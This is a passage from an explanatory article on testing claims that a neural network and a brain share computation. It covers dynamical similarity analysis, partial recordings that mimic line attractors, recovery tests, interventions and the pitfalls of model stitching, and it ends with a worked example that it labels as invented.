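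Their simulations look more reassuring. They corrupted the inputs in ten ways, such as adding noise or masking parts of the signal, and correlated the resulting distances with those from the true inputs. The correlations tended to stay above 0.75 even when the error was nearly as large as the input. The two results are compatible. If every system's input is equally corrupted, every fit shifts in a similar way, so the order of the distances can stay the same. This would not apply when comparing a model whose input is known with a brain whose input is guessed.

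In another test, Huang and colleagues studied networks learning to reach for targets and replaced the true input with various substitutes. Even random numbers gave state distances that correlated strongly with the correct ones. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that correcting for the input made little difference in this task. The input distances did depend on the quality of the substitute, and a combination of the network's actions and positions worked well.

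They also trained 15 simulated flies to track an odour to its source in a turbulent wind, and compared the five best, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, with the five worst, which never succeeded. The best were significantly more alike in their input-driven dynamics, but the state distances did not differ significantly between the groups. Ordinary DSA cannot make this distinction. However, a fly's movements determine what it smells next, so the input partly depends on the state, and successful flies presumably meet different inputs from unsuccessful ones.

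The only brain recordings in the study come from rats that listened to clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more. Huang and colleagues used the click counts as the input and compared activity before and after the rat had apparently made up its mind. Afterwards, activity lasted longer and the clicks affected it less. A measure of how strongly the input could drive the activity fell by a median of 48%. One would expect these changes if the rat had stopped weighing evidence. The ordinary regression did not show the same pattern, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the unrecorded neurons. That is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on the fitting method, and it cannot be checked directly because the rat's true dynamics are unknown.

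### When most of the neurons are missing

In principle, Takens' theorem could compensate for missing neurons, because it allows an analyst to reconstruct a whole system from delayed readings of one measurement. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (Yap and Eftekhari, 2014) explains that if the states lie on an attractor of dimension *d* and there is no noise, more than 2*d* delayed readings are enough for almost every smooth measurement. For a ring, *d* is 1, so three readings are enough.

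The theorem guarantees that different states get different stacks of readings, but not that the stacks are far apart. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that distant states may have similar stacks, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. The theorem also leaves out certain exceptional systems, such as a ring attractor at rest. A neuron that fires most when an animal faces north may fire equally at 30° to either side. If the animal keeps still, every delayed reading is the same for both headings, so no number of delays will separate them.

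A fitted model can also reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons almost perfectly and still get the mechanism wrong. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed this in 2024, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each group of neurons passes its activity to the next. No group in the chain stays active for long, so the memory lasts only until the activity reaches the end.

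Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each recording, supplying the true input. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both looked like line attractors, although the chain is not one. In each model, the slowest signal lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. Earlier studies had accepted a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor.

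They worked out why this happens in chains that receive only random noise. A long line of unrecorded neurons drives the last recorded neuron, so its activity changes slowly. The fitted model has no upstream neuron that could explain this slowness. As the unrecorded part of the chain grows, the fitted matrix approaches the true connections among the recorded neurons plus a false connection of strength 1 from the last recorded neuron to itself, which is the self-excitation of a line attractor.

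The error arises in circuits with strong one-way connections. In nonlinear networks of this kind, four fitting methods all produced the wrong attractors, often including cycles that the real network did not have. Qian and colleagues prove that if the connections are symmetric, partial recording never makes activity appear to last longer than the slowest signal in the true circuit, and a circuit close enough to a perfect line attractor still looks like one.

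Qian and colleagues did not run DSA on the two circuits, but they plotted the delayed readings of each, using 5, 10 and 20 delays, and the plots did not appear to distinguish the circuits. This suggests that DSA might also fail to distinguish them, but does not establish it, because a plot of the two main directions could miss a difference that DSA would pick up. InputDSA's good scores with two of 20 dimensions recorded show only that runs of the same system gave similar fits, which would also happen if every fit were wrong in the same way.

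*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports much the same mistake in an unconstrained model of a simulated zebrafish brain. The model replaced the input from one population of neurons with false recurrent activity in the population that received it. A second model recovered the correct pattern when the researchers specified where connections between the two populations existed, but not how strong they were. Anatomical data can therefore rule out some explanations that activity data alone cannot.

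Refitting with different random subsets of neurons is a useful check, because *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that very sparse samples can give widely varying dynamics even when the equations are known. But refitting would not reveal the error with the chain if the same error occurred in most subsets. When one system is a model, the researcher should also record only as many of its units as the experiment recorded from the brain. Otherwise, part of the distance may come from comparing a complete recording with an incomplete one.

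### Choosing the delays and the rank

With too few delays, different states share the same readings. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) lists several ways to choose the number of delays, including a test for false neighbours. False neighbours are stacks of readings that look alike but separate when the analyst adds another delay, as the readings of 0 did in the earlier quarter-turn example. Too many delays spread the data over unnecessary dimensions and make the rule harder to fit.

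Behrad and colleagues tested their automatic threshold for choosing the rank on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, after mixing the variables into 128 simulated measurements. The threshold found the correct rank of 3 when noise was moderate. But it was designed to remove noise, so the rank it selects may not give the rule that predicts best.

Huang and colleagues choose both settings by prediction. They fit the rule on one part of the data and predict the next step in another part, then take the rank at which the error stops falling steeply and a number of delays that predicts well at that rank. They measure the error relative to simply copying the last reading, and the one-unit system with the slowly varying input shows why that matters:

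| Rule based on | Variance explained | Error relative to copying |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 93% | 0.99 |
| Current and previous readings | 95% | 0.89 |
| Current reading and input | 100% | 0 |

The first rule explains 93% of the variance but is hardly better than assuming that nothing changes. The second forecasts better, and an analyst without the input would be right to prefer it for that reason, but it mixes the input's decay rate with the system's own. Held-out prediction selects settings that suit the recording, but it cannot show that the recording reflects the system alone. The chain is an even clearer case, because its activity is so nearly low-dimensional that the usual choice, the smallest model that explains most of the variance, would have at most two dimensions, too few to represent a chain.

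The search also has to cover a wide enough range. For the simulated flies, Huang and colleagues chose 40 delays, the largest number they tried, so a larger number might have given better predictions.

The analyst should choose the settings before looking at the distances, and use the same ones for both systems. The analyst should then repeat the comparison with all the settings that predict nearly as well, and report how often the conclusion holds. Similarly, Ostrow and colleagues reported how well DSA identified learning rules on average over many settings, as well as at the best one. If model 1 is closer to the brain than model 2 at one rank and farther away at the next, the data do not support either ordering of the models.

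### Sampling rate, noise and the amount of data

An eigenvalue describes the change over one time step, so it depends on how long the step is. A signal that halves every 100 milliseconds has an eigenvalue of 0.93 at steps of 10 milliseconds and 0.71 at steps of 50. Directly comparing recordings made at these two step lengths would give a distance of 0.23, even though they come from the same system. The analyst can avoid this by resampling both recordings at the same rate, but the rate must be fast enough, because an oscillation sampled exactly once per cycle gives the same reading every time and can't be distinguished from a constant signal.

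Smoothing makes activity at nearby times more correlated. In the rat study, the researchers counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins and smoothed the counts over past bins with a Gaussian of width 250 milliseconds. Pure noise smoothed this way has a correlation of about 0.89 between neighbouring bins, so a one-step fit would show a dependence on earlier activity that was absent before smoothing. This does not by itself explain the difference between activity before and after the decision, since both were smoothed in the same way, but it would matter when comparing smoothed recordings with an unsmoothed model.

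Measurement noise has the opposite effect. If a system keeps 90% of its activity at each step and the noise has a quarter of the activity's variance, a one-step fit estimates that the system keeps only 0.9/1.25, or 72%. A brain's activity can therefore appear to decay faster than a model's only because the brain recording is noisier. Adding matching noise to the model's activity before fitting makes the comparison fairer.

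Short recordings inflate DSA distances much as noise inflates the distances in an RDM. When the data are whitened and the present predicts little of the future, each entry of the fitted matrix has an error of about 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of time steps. With 1,000 steps and a rank of 10, the errors in the 100 entries together put the fitted matrix at a distance of about 0.3 from the true one. At a rank of 50, the distance is about 1.6. When two fits are compared, the best rotation removes some of the distance caused by these errors, but pairs of systems with less data will still tend to look farther apart.

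### Baselines

A DSA distance therefore needs a noise floor, the distance expected between two recordings of the same system. Huang and colleagues estimate it by splitting a recording in half and comparing the halves. In their simulations, the distance between halves was about as small as the distance between separate runs of one system with new inputs, and much smaller than the distance between different systems. The exception was the input distance from ordinary regression, which was about as large between halves of one recording as between different systems, so that method was not measuring what it was supposed to measure.

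Each half contains only half the data, so the floor is somewhat high. The analyst can correct for this by also using halves when comparing different systems. Split halves share their neurons, their noise level and usually their kind of input, so comparing them can't expose errors from those sources. The analyst can check for some of these errors by repeating the fit on new runs with different inputs, on different subsets of neurons and, for a model, on networks retrained from new starting weights. If two networks trained in the same way are as far from each other as they are from the brain, the analyst can learn little about either network from its distance to the brain.

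Shuffling the time steps gives a baseline for the opposite mistake, because it destroys the dynamics but leaves every individual reading intact. Comparing two shuffled recordings can mislead, however. If the analyst stacks delayed copies and keeps every direction, the best rule for each recording just moves the readings down the stack, as it did for the coins and dice, so the two match almost perfectly even though neither has any dynamics left. It is more useful to compare the brain recording with its own shuffled version. If a model is no closer to the brain than that shuffled version is, its DSA score gives no reason to think that it shares the brain's dynamics.

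## Checking a claim of shared computation before accepting it

An author or reviewer can check a claim of shared computation in four steps: state the claim and the alternatives to it, simulate data to test whether the analysis could tell them apart, intervene on at least one of the systems, and word the conclusion to fit the results. Running the simulations before collecting data is worthwhile because they may show that the planned experiment could not settle the question.

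### Name the claim and its rivals

The claim that "the model computes like the cortex" is too vague to check. The author has to say whether the two share behaviour, decodable information, geometry, dynamics or mechanism, and over which stimuli and what time period. RSA is the wrong tool for a claim about how work is divided among units, because RSA scores hardly changed when Bertram and colleagues reorganised the units of their networks. A comparison of encoding manifolds would suit that claim better.

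A serious rival is a system that computes differently but could plausibly get the same score. For the claim that a visual area relies on recurrence, rivals include a feedforward network trained on the same images, an untrained copy of the recurrent network, and a table of distances in a simple feature such as size. The rivals need the same treatment as the favoured model. If the favoured model's score comes from the best of all its layers, each rival network's score should too.

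Models often differ only slightly in their scores. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used regression to predict recordings from macaque visual cortex with many networks of quite different designs. In three of the four areas they examined, the standard deviation of the networks' scores was below 0.03.

### Simulate data from every candidate

A recovery test treats each candidate model in turn as if it were the brain. The analyst takes one model's responses to the planned stimuli, limits them to the number of units and trials the experiment would record, and adds a realistic amount of noise. The analyst then uses the planned analysis to compare these data with every candidate, including the model that produced them. After many repetitions, the analyst can report how often that model ranked first and which other models beat it.

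The test also gives an estimate of how often the rivals on the list would match despite computing differently. The argument from similarity to shared computation depends on this rate, which is its least certain premise.

In *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016), Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen ran a recovery test on AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They treated its five convolutional layers as rival models of a brain region. For each layer, they simulated fMRI data from 12 people viewing 92 photographs, with 500 voxels per person. Each voxel averaged the activity of units close together in the layer's map of the image.

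Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen then used ordinary RSA to compare the simulated data with the RDM of each layer's own units. The true layer scored highest when the data came from layer 1, 2 or 5, but another layer scored higher when they came from layer 3 or 4. The true layer never scored significantly higher than all the others, partly because the noise was deliberately set high, at about the level of a small fMRI study.

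Local averaging causes errors like these because neighbouring neurons are not a random sample. For example, two neighbouring neurons in V1 might respond to the left half of the image, one to horizontal bars and one to vertical bars, while another two neighbours do the same for the right half. A horizontal bar on the left, a vertical bar on the left and a horizontal bar on the right each activate a different neuron, so every pair of these stimuli has a squared distance of 2. If one voxel averages the left pair of neurons and another averages the right pair, both bars on the left produce the pattern (0.5, 0). The distance between them is then 0, so the difference in orientation is lost. The bar on the right produces (0, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each of the others, so the difference in position is preserved.

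### Model the measurement as well as the brain

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's remedy was to add a measurement model, a simulation of how voxels sample the units. They did not assume that they knew how widely a voxel averages. For each layer *m*, they tried 20 averaging ranges *θ*ᵢ, predicted an RDM for each, and calculated how probable the observed RDM **d** would be. With equal prior probabilities for the layers, the probability of a layer given the data is

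*p*(*m* | **d**) ∝ (1/20) Σ *p*(**d** | *m*, *θ*ᵢ)

This analysis identified the correct layer in 58 of the 60 simulated datasets, and in all five cases when it combined the 12 people.

The gain came from the measurement model, not from the switch to probabilities. Without that model, the same Bayesian analysis attributed data from layers 2, 4 and 5 to layer 3, with a probability close to 1. A reader who saw only the probability would have had no reason to doubt it. With ordinary RSA, the reader would at least have seen that even the true layer stayed below the noise ceiling for layers 2 to 5, which suggested that something was missing from every model.

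The result of 58 out of 60 is a best case, because the simulated voxels averaged units the way the analysis assumed, and only the range and the noise level were unknown. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had not yet tried the method on real fMRI data, and it had no check for the case where every candidate model is wrong. The method also needs a spatial layout for the model's units. Convolutional layers have one, but for many other networks the researcher would have to invent it.

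### Recovery without the true model, and with flexible fits

Regression can pick the wrong model even without noise or voxels. Han and colleagues removed both by using one artificial network's activity in place of brain data and testing six networks as candidates. One candidate had the same design as the target, usually with different starting weights. Regression picked the correct design for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was the recurrent network CORnet-S, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly reported recurrence.

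CKA, which is closely related to RSA, ranked the correct design first for every target. This is encouraging, but no list of models contains the brain itself. Han and colleagues therefore ran a harder test in which the exact design was missing and the analysis only had to identify the family. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, which use an operation called attention, with three target networks. The table shows the number of layers in each target for which the two families' scores did not differ significantly:

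| Target | Family | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 | 1 |

This is the more relevant test for a study that claims the brain uses convolution or attention, because the study's candidate models will differ from the brain in many other ways.

Han and colleagues also found that they could identify networks better with realistic images than with images of texture and noise. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so part of the advantage may come from the number of images.

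Recovery becomes harder when the analysis lets each model adjust to the data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. A network predicts the choice from the inner products of its response patterns, since the odd one out should be the picture left over by the most similar pair. If the rows of **X** are the response patterns, the fitted similarities are

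**S** = (**XW**)(**XW**)ᵀ

where **W** is a matrix chosen to predict people's choices. Without **W**, the network's geometry is fixed. With it, the analysis can stretch and mix the network's features.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match that of people. They then generated artificial choices from each network and refitted all 20 networks to them. With 100,000 choices, far more than most experiments collect, the network that had generated the choices ranked first less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still ranked first less than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores are informative, but the best-scoring network would often be the wrong one.

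Recovery was no better when every network had the same number of adjustable weights, so differences in that number do not explain these errors. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly selected as the best match for data that other networks had generated. Networks whose geometry changed a lot when fitted to human choices were also harder to recover. Restricting **W** made recovery more accurate but predictions of human choices less accurate, so choosing an analysis for its predictive accuracy can lead to the one least able to identify the right model.

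Avitan and Golan point out that their results cannot show how severe the problem is for neural data, which provide many continuous measurements per trial instead of one choice. RSA with fixed RDMs also leaves much less room for adjustment. But if an analyst reweights features or picks the best of many layers, the recovery test has to include those steps.

### Ablation and perturbation

Recovery tests show whether an analysis can separate the candidates, but only an intervention can show that a system uses the activity being compared.

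The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher silences some units and observes what the system can no longer do. The results can mislead. If two units carry the same signal and the output follows whichever is more active, silencing either one changes nothing, although the system depends on the pair. If another unit is always on and keeps the rest active enough to respond, silencing it ruins performance, although it carries no information about the stimulus. It therefore helps to silence units in groups as well as singly, and to compare the result with silencing the same number of random units. It also helps to look at which mistakes appear, because two systems can lose the same amount of accuracy for unrelated reasons.

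A perturbation changes activity instead of removing it. This allows more specific predictions, but it can push a system into states that never occur naturally. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by using activity from another trial. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network sums three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activity thought to represent 4 + 5 into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the output of that run should change from 6 to 12, because the network now adds 3 to 9.

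*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on such tests means that every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the proposed algorithm. If two systems both match one algorithm in this way, that is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching RDMs. However, researchers often have to search through many mappings from the algorithm's variables to the network's activity, so they should run the same search with an algorithm they know is wrong to see how high it can score.

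### Interventions that cross between brain and network

Few studies of vision have combined an intervention with a comparison between a brain and a network. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, analyse the only two they knew of.

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that would control neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. They fitted a linear map from the network's units to each recorded site. They then searched by computer for images predicted to drive one site beyond its usual maximum, or to activate one site while keeping the others quiet. The images controlled the sites largely as intended, even though they looked unlike the ones used to fit the map.

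This is a stricter test than predicting responses to more photographs. But as Grujičić and Illari point out, it traces the causal chain only from the image to the neuron. Bashivan and colleagues did not follow the effects on later areas or on the animal's ability to recognise objects. Driving a neuron beyond its normal range may also reveal little about what it normally does.

In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love replaced a network layer's activity with brain recordings, translated by a linear map, and checked whether the rest of the network still labelled the objects correctly. This connects brain activity to a task, which RSA does not do. Recordings from every visual area they tested, from the earliest to the latest, worked best when inserted into the network's late layers.

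That conflicts with the usual scheme, which Bashivan and colleagues followed, of matching early areas to early layers. Grujičić and Illari conclude that the two studies improved prediction and control but have not yet explained how the brain recognises objects, because the studies give conflicting accounts of which part does what. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an early area could respond mainly to edges, and so resemble an early layer, while also carrying enough information about the object to drive a late one. In that case, success in the late layer shows that the area contains the information, but the brain might not use it there.

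### Stitching two networks together

Stitching makes a similar swap between two artificial networks by joining the front of one to the back of the other with a trained connector. Researchers call the joined layers similar if the combined network performs about as well as the network that supplied the back. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single affine connector, a matrix plus a constant, can often join networks of the same design without a significant loss in performance. This looks like direct evidence that the networks' parts are interchangeable.

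A stitched network's high accuracy may come from the connector rather than from similarity between the layers it joins. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected a late layer of one small network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves. Every layer should be most similar to itself, but with connectors trained on the task, this was true in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small transformer. They argue that such a connector produces unnatural activity patterns that happen to make the receiving layers give the right answer.

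Their alternative, direct matching, trains the connector to reproduce the receiving layer's usual activity. It matched every layer to itself, but this test is easy because a connector that changes nothing is a perfect solution. Between separately trained copies of ResNet-18, direct matching found the corresponding layer 66% of the time when judged by accuracy. Connectors trained on the task found it 35% of the time, and linear CKA, which needs no connector, found it 96% of the time.

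Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give the clearest false matches. They took the front of a network that had seen only patches of plain colour and joined it to the back of one that recognised grey handwritten digits. After they trained the connector to assign each colour to a digit class, the combination was 100% accurate, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task. They also replaced the front network with random noise arranged in clusters, one per class, and this too gave 100% accuracy at the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

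If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, some matrix will map them to any ten chosen points. The connector can therefore move each cluster to a place where the receiving network gives the desired label, whatever the clusters originally meant. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by stitching the front of a network to its own back with the labels shifted, so that the front's response to a 7 led the back to output 8. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may not have found a connector that works.

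These experiments differ from normal practice because they train the connector on a new task. But Smith and colleagues also found a false match under normal conditions, between a network that relied on the colour of the background and one that relied on the shape of the digit. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the noise control whenever a paper uses stitching to support a claim. If clustered noise works as well as the front network, the score is not evidence that the two networks use the same information.

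Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair. For each training image, they start from noise and search for another input that produces almost the same activity in the front network. They then train the connector to reproduce the second network's own responses to these artificial inputs. If both networks rely on the same features, the second network should respond to each artificial input much as it does to the original image. If they rely on different features, the connector learns the wrong relation and fails on ordinary images.

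Athanasiadis and colleagues tested their repair to stitching on a normal network and one that relied on coloured pixels. With the repair, the measured similarity fell to chance, while ordinary stitching rated the deep layers as highly similar. The repair is promising, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed true similarity to check it against. It would also be hard to use with a brain as the front system, because it requires searching for inputs that leave the brain's activity unchanged.

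### Claims and checks

| Claim | Suitable measure | Main way it fails | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Agreement on individual answers, including mistakes | The tested trials are too easy to separate the systems | Use longer delays or unusual stimuli |
| Same decodable information | Linear readouts tested on new stimuli | A large shared difference hides a smaller one that only one system has | Test each property separately |
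| Same geometry | RSA with a noise ceiling | Correlated features or the recording method produce the match | Compare feature RDMs and run a recovery test with a measurement model |
| Same dynamics | DSA, or InputDSA if the input is known | Inputs or unrecorded neurons distort the fitted rule | Measure the noise floor and simulate rivals with the same partial recording |
| Same mechanism | The same interventions on both systems | The intervention or connector creates the effect | Use control interventions and predict the result in advance |

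### An invented claim, worked through

This study and its numbers are invented. Monkeys hear one of 20 tones and report its pitch after a delay of one second. Researchers record 150 neurons in a cortical area and train a recurrent network on the same task. The network holds the pitch on a line attractor. The network's RDM has a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with the animals' RDMs, under a noise ceiling of 0.7, and the DSA distance between the network and the area is small. The researchers conclude in their draft that "the area remembers pitch by the same recurrent computation as the model."

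A claim of shared computation is about mechanism, but the RSA and DSA scores measure geometry and dynamics. One serious alternative explanation is a feedforward chain like the one Qian and colleagues simulated, in which activity moves from one group of units to the next. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) might be explained much more simply by the differences in pitch between the tones.

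If the animals' RDMs differ only by independent noise, the model's correlation with the RDM they share is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The square of that is 0.73, so the model accounts for about 73% of the variance in their shared geometry. That is a good partial match, but two models could both score 0.6 while their own RDMs correlated at only 0.47. The table of pitch differences might score as high, since tones of similar pitch will produce similar responses in almost any auditory area.

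The DSA result supports the claim that linear rules fitted to the two recordings, with the chosen delays and rank, nearly agree after rotation. Without a noise floor, nobody can judge whether the distance is small. Even a small distance would not establish recurrence, because a feedforward chain can look like a line attractor when only some of its neurons are recorded.

The researchers can use a recovery test to weigh the two results together. They simulate 200 experiments from the recurrent network and 200 from the chain, recording 150 units each time and adding as much noise as in the brain data. They then count the simulations that produce both a correlation of at least 0.6 and a DSA distance no larger than the real one. Suppose 160 simulations of the recurrent network and 100 of the chain do so. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so someone who thought the two models equally likely should now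 give the recurrent network a probability of 62%. The results are counted jointly because they come from the same neurons and so are not independent evidence.

The researchers could then design a better experiment that varies loudness separately from pitch and adds a delay of five seconds, which is longer than activity takes to reach the end of the chain. Suppose new simulations give both results in 150 cases for the recurrent network and 10 for the chain. If the real experiment also gave both results, the ratio would be 15, and the probability that the recurrent network is right would be 94%, assuming that one of these two models is right.

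The claim about mechanism still needs an intervention, such as briefly stimulating a few neurons during the delay. In a line attractor, a pulse that moves the activity along the line shifts the remembered pitch until the end of the trial. In a chain whose output adds up all the groups, the shift lasts only until the extra activity passes the last group, so it should fade sooner when the stimulated neurons are near the end of the chain. The researchers should write down both predictions beforehand and apply the same pulse to a neighbouring area as a control.

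With only the original two numbers, the conclusion could read: "For these 20 tones and a one-second delay, the model accounts for about 73% of the variance in the geometry shared by the animals. Linear rules fitted to the model and the area are similar at the settings we used. We have not tested whether a feedforward chain would match equally well." If the redesigned experiment succeeds, it would justify adding that the results favour the recurrent model over the chain. Claiming that the area holds pitch through recurrent activity would also require the stimulation to have the predicted effect.
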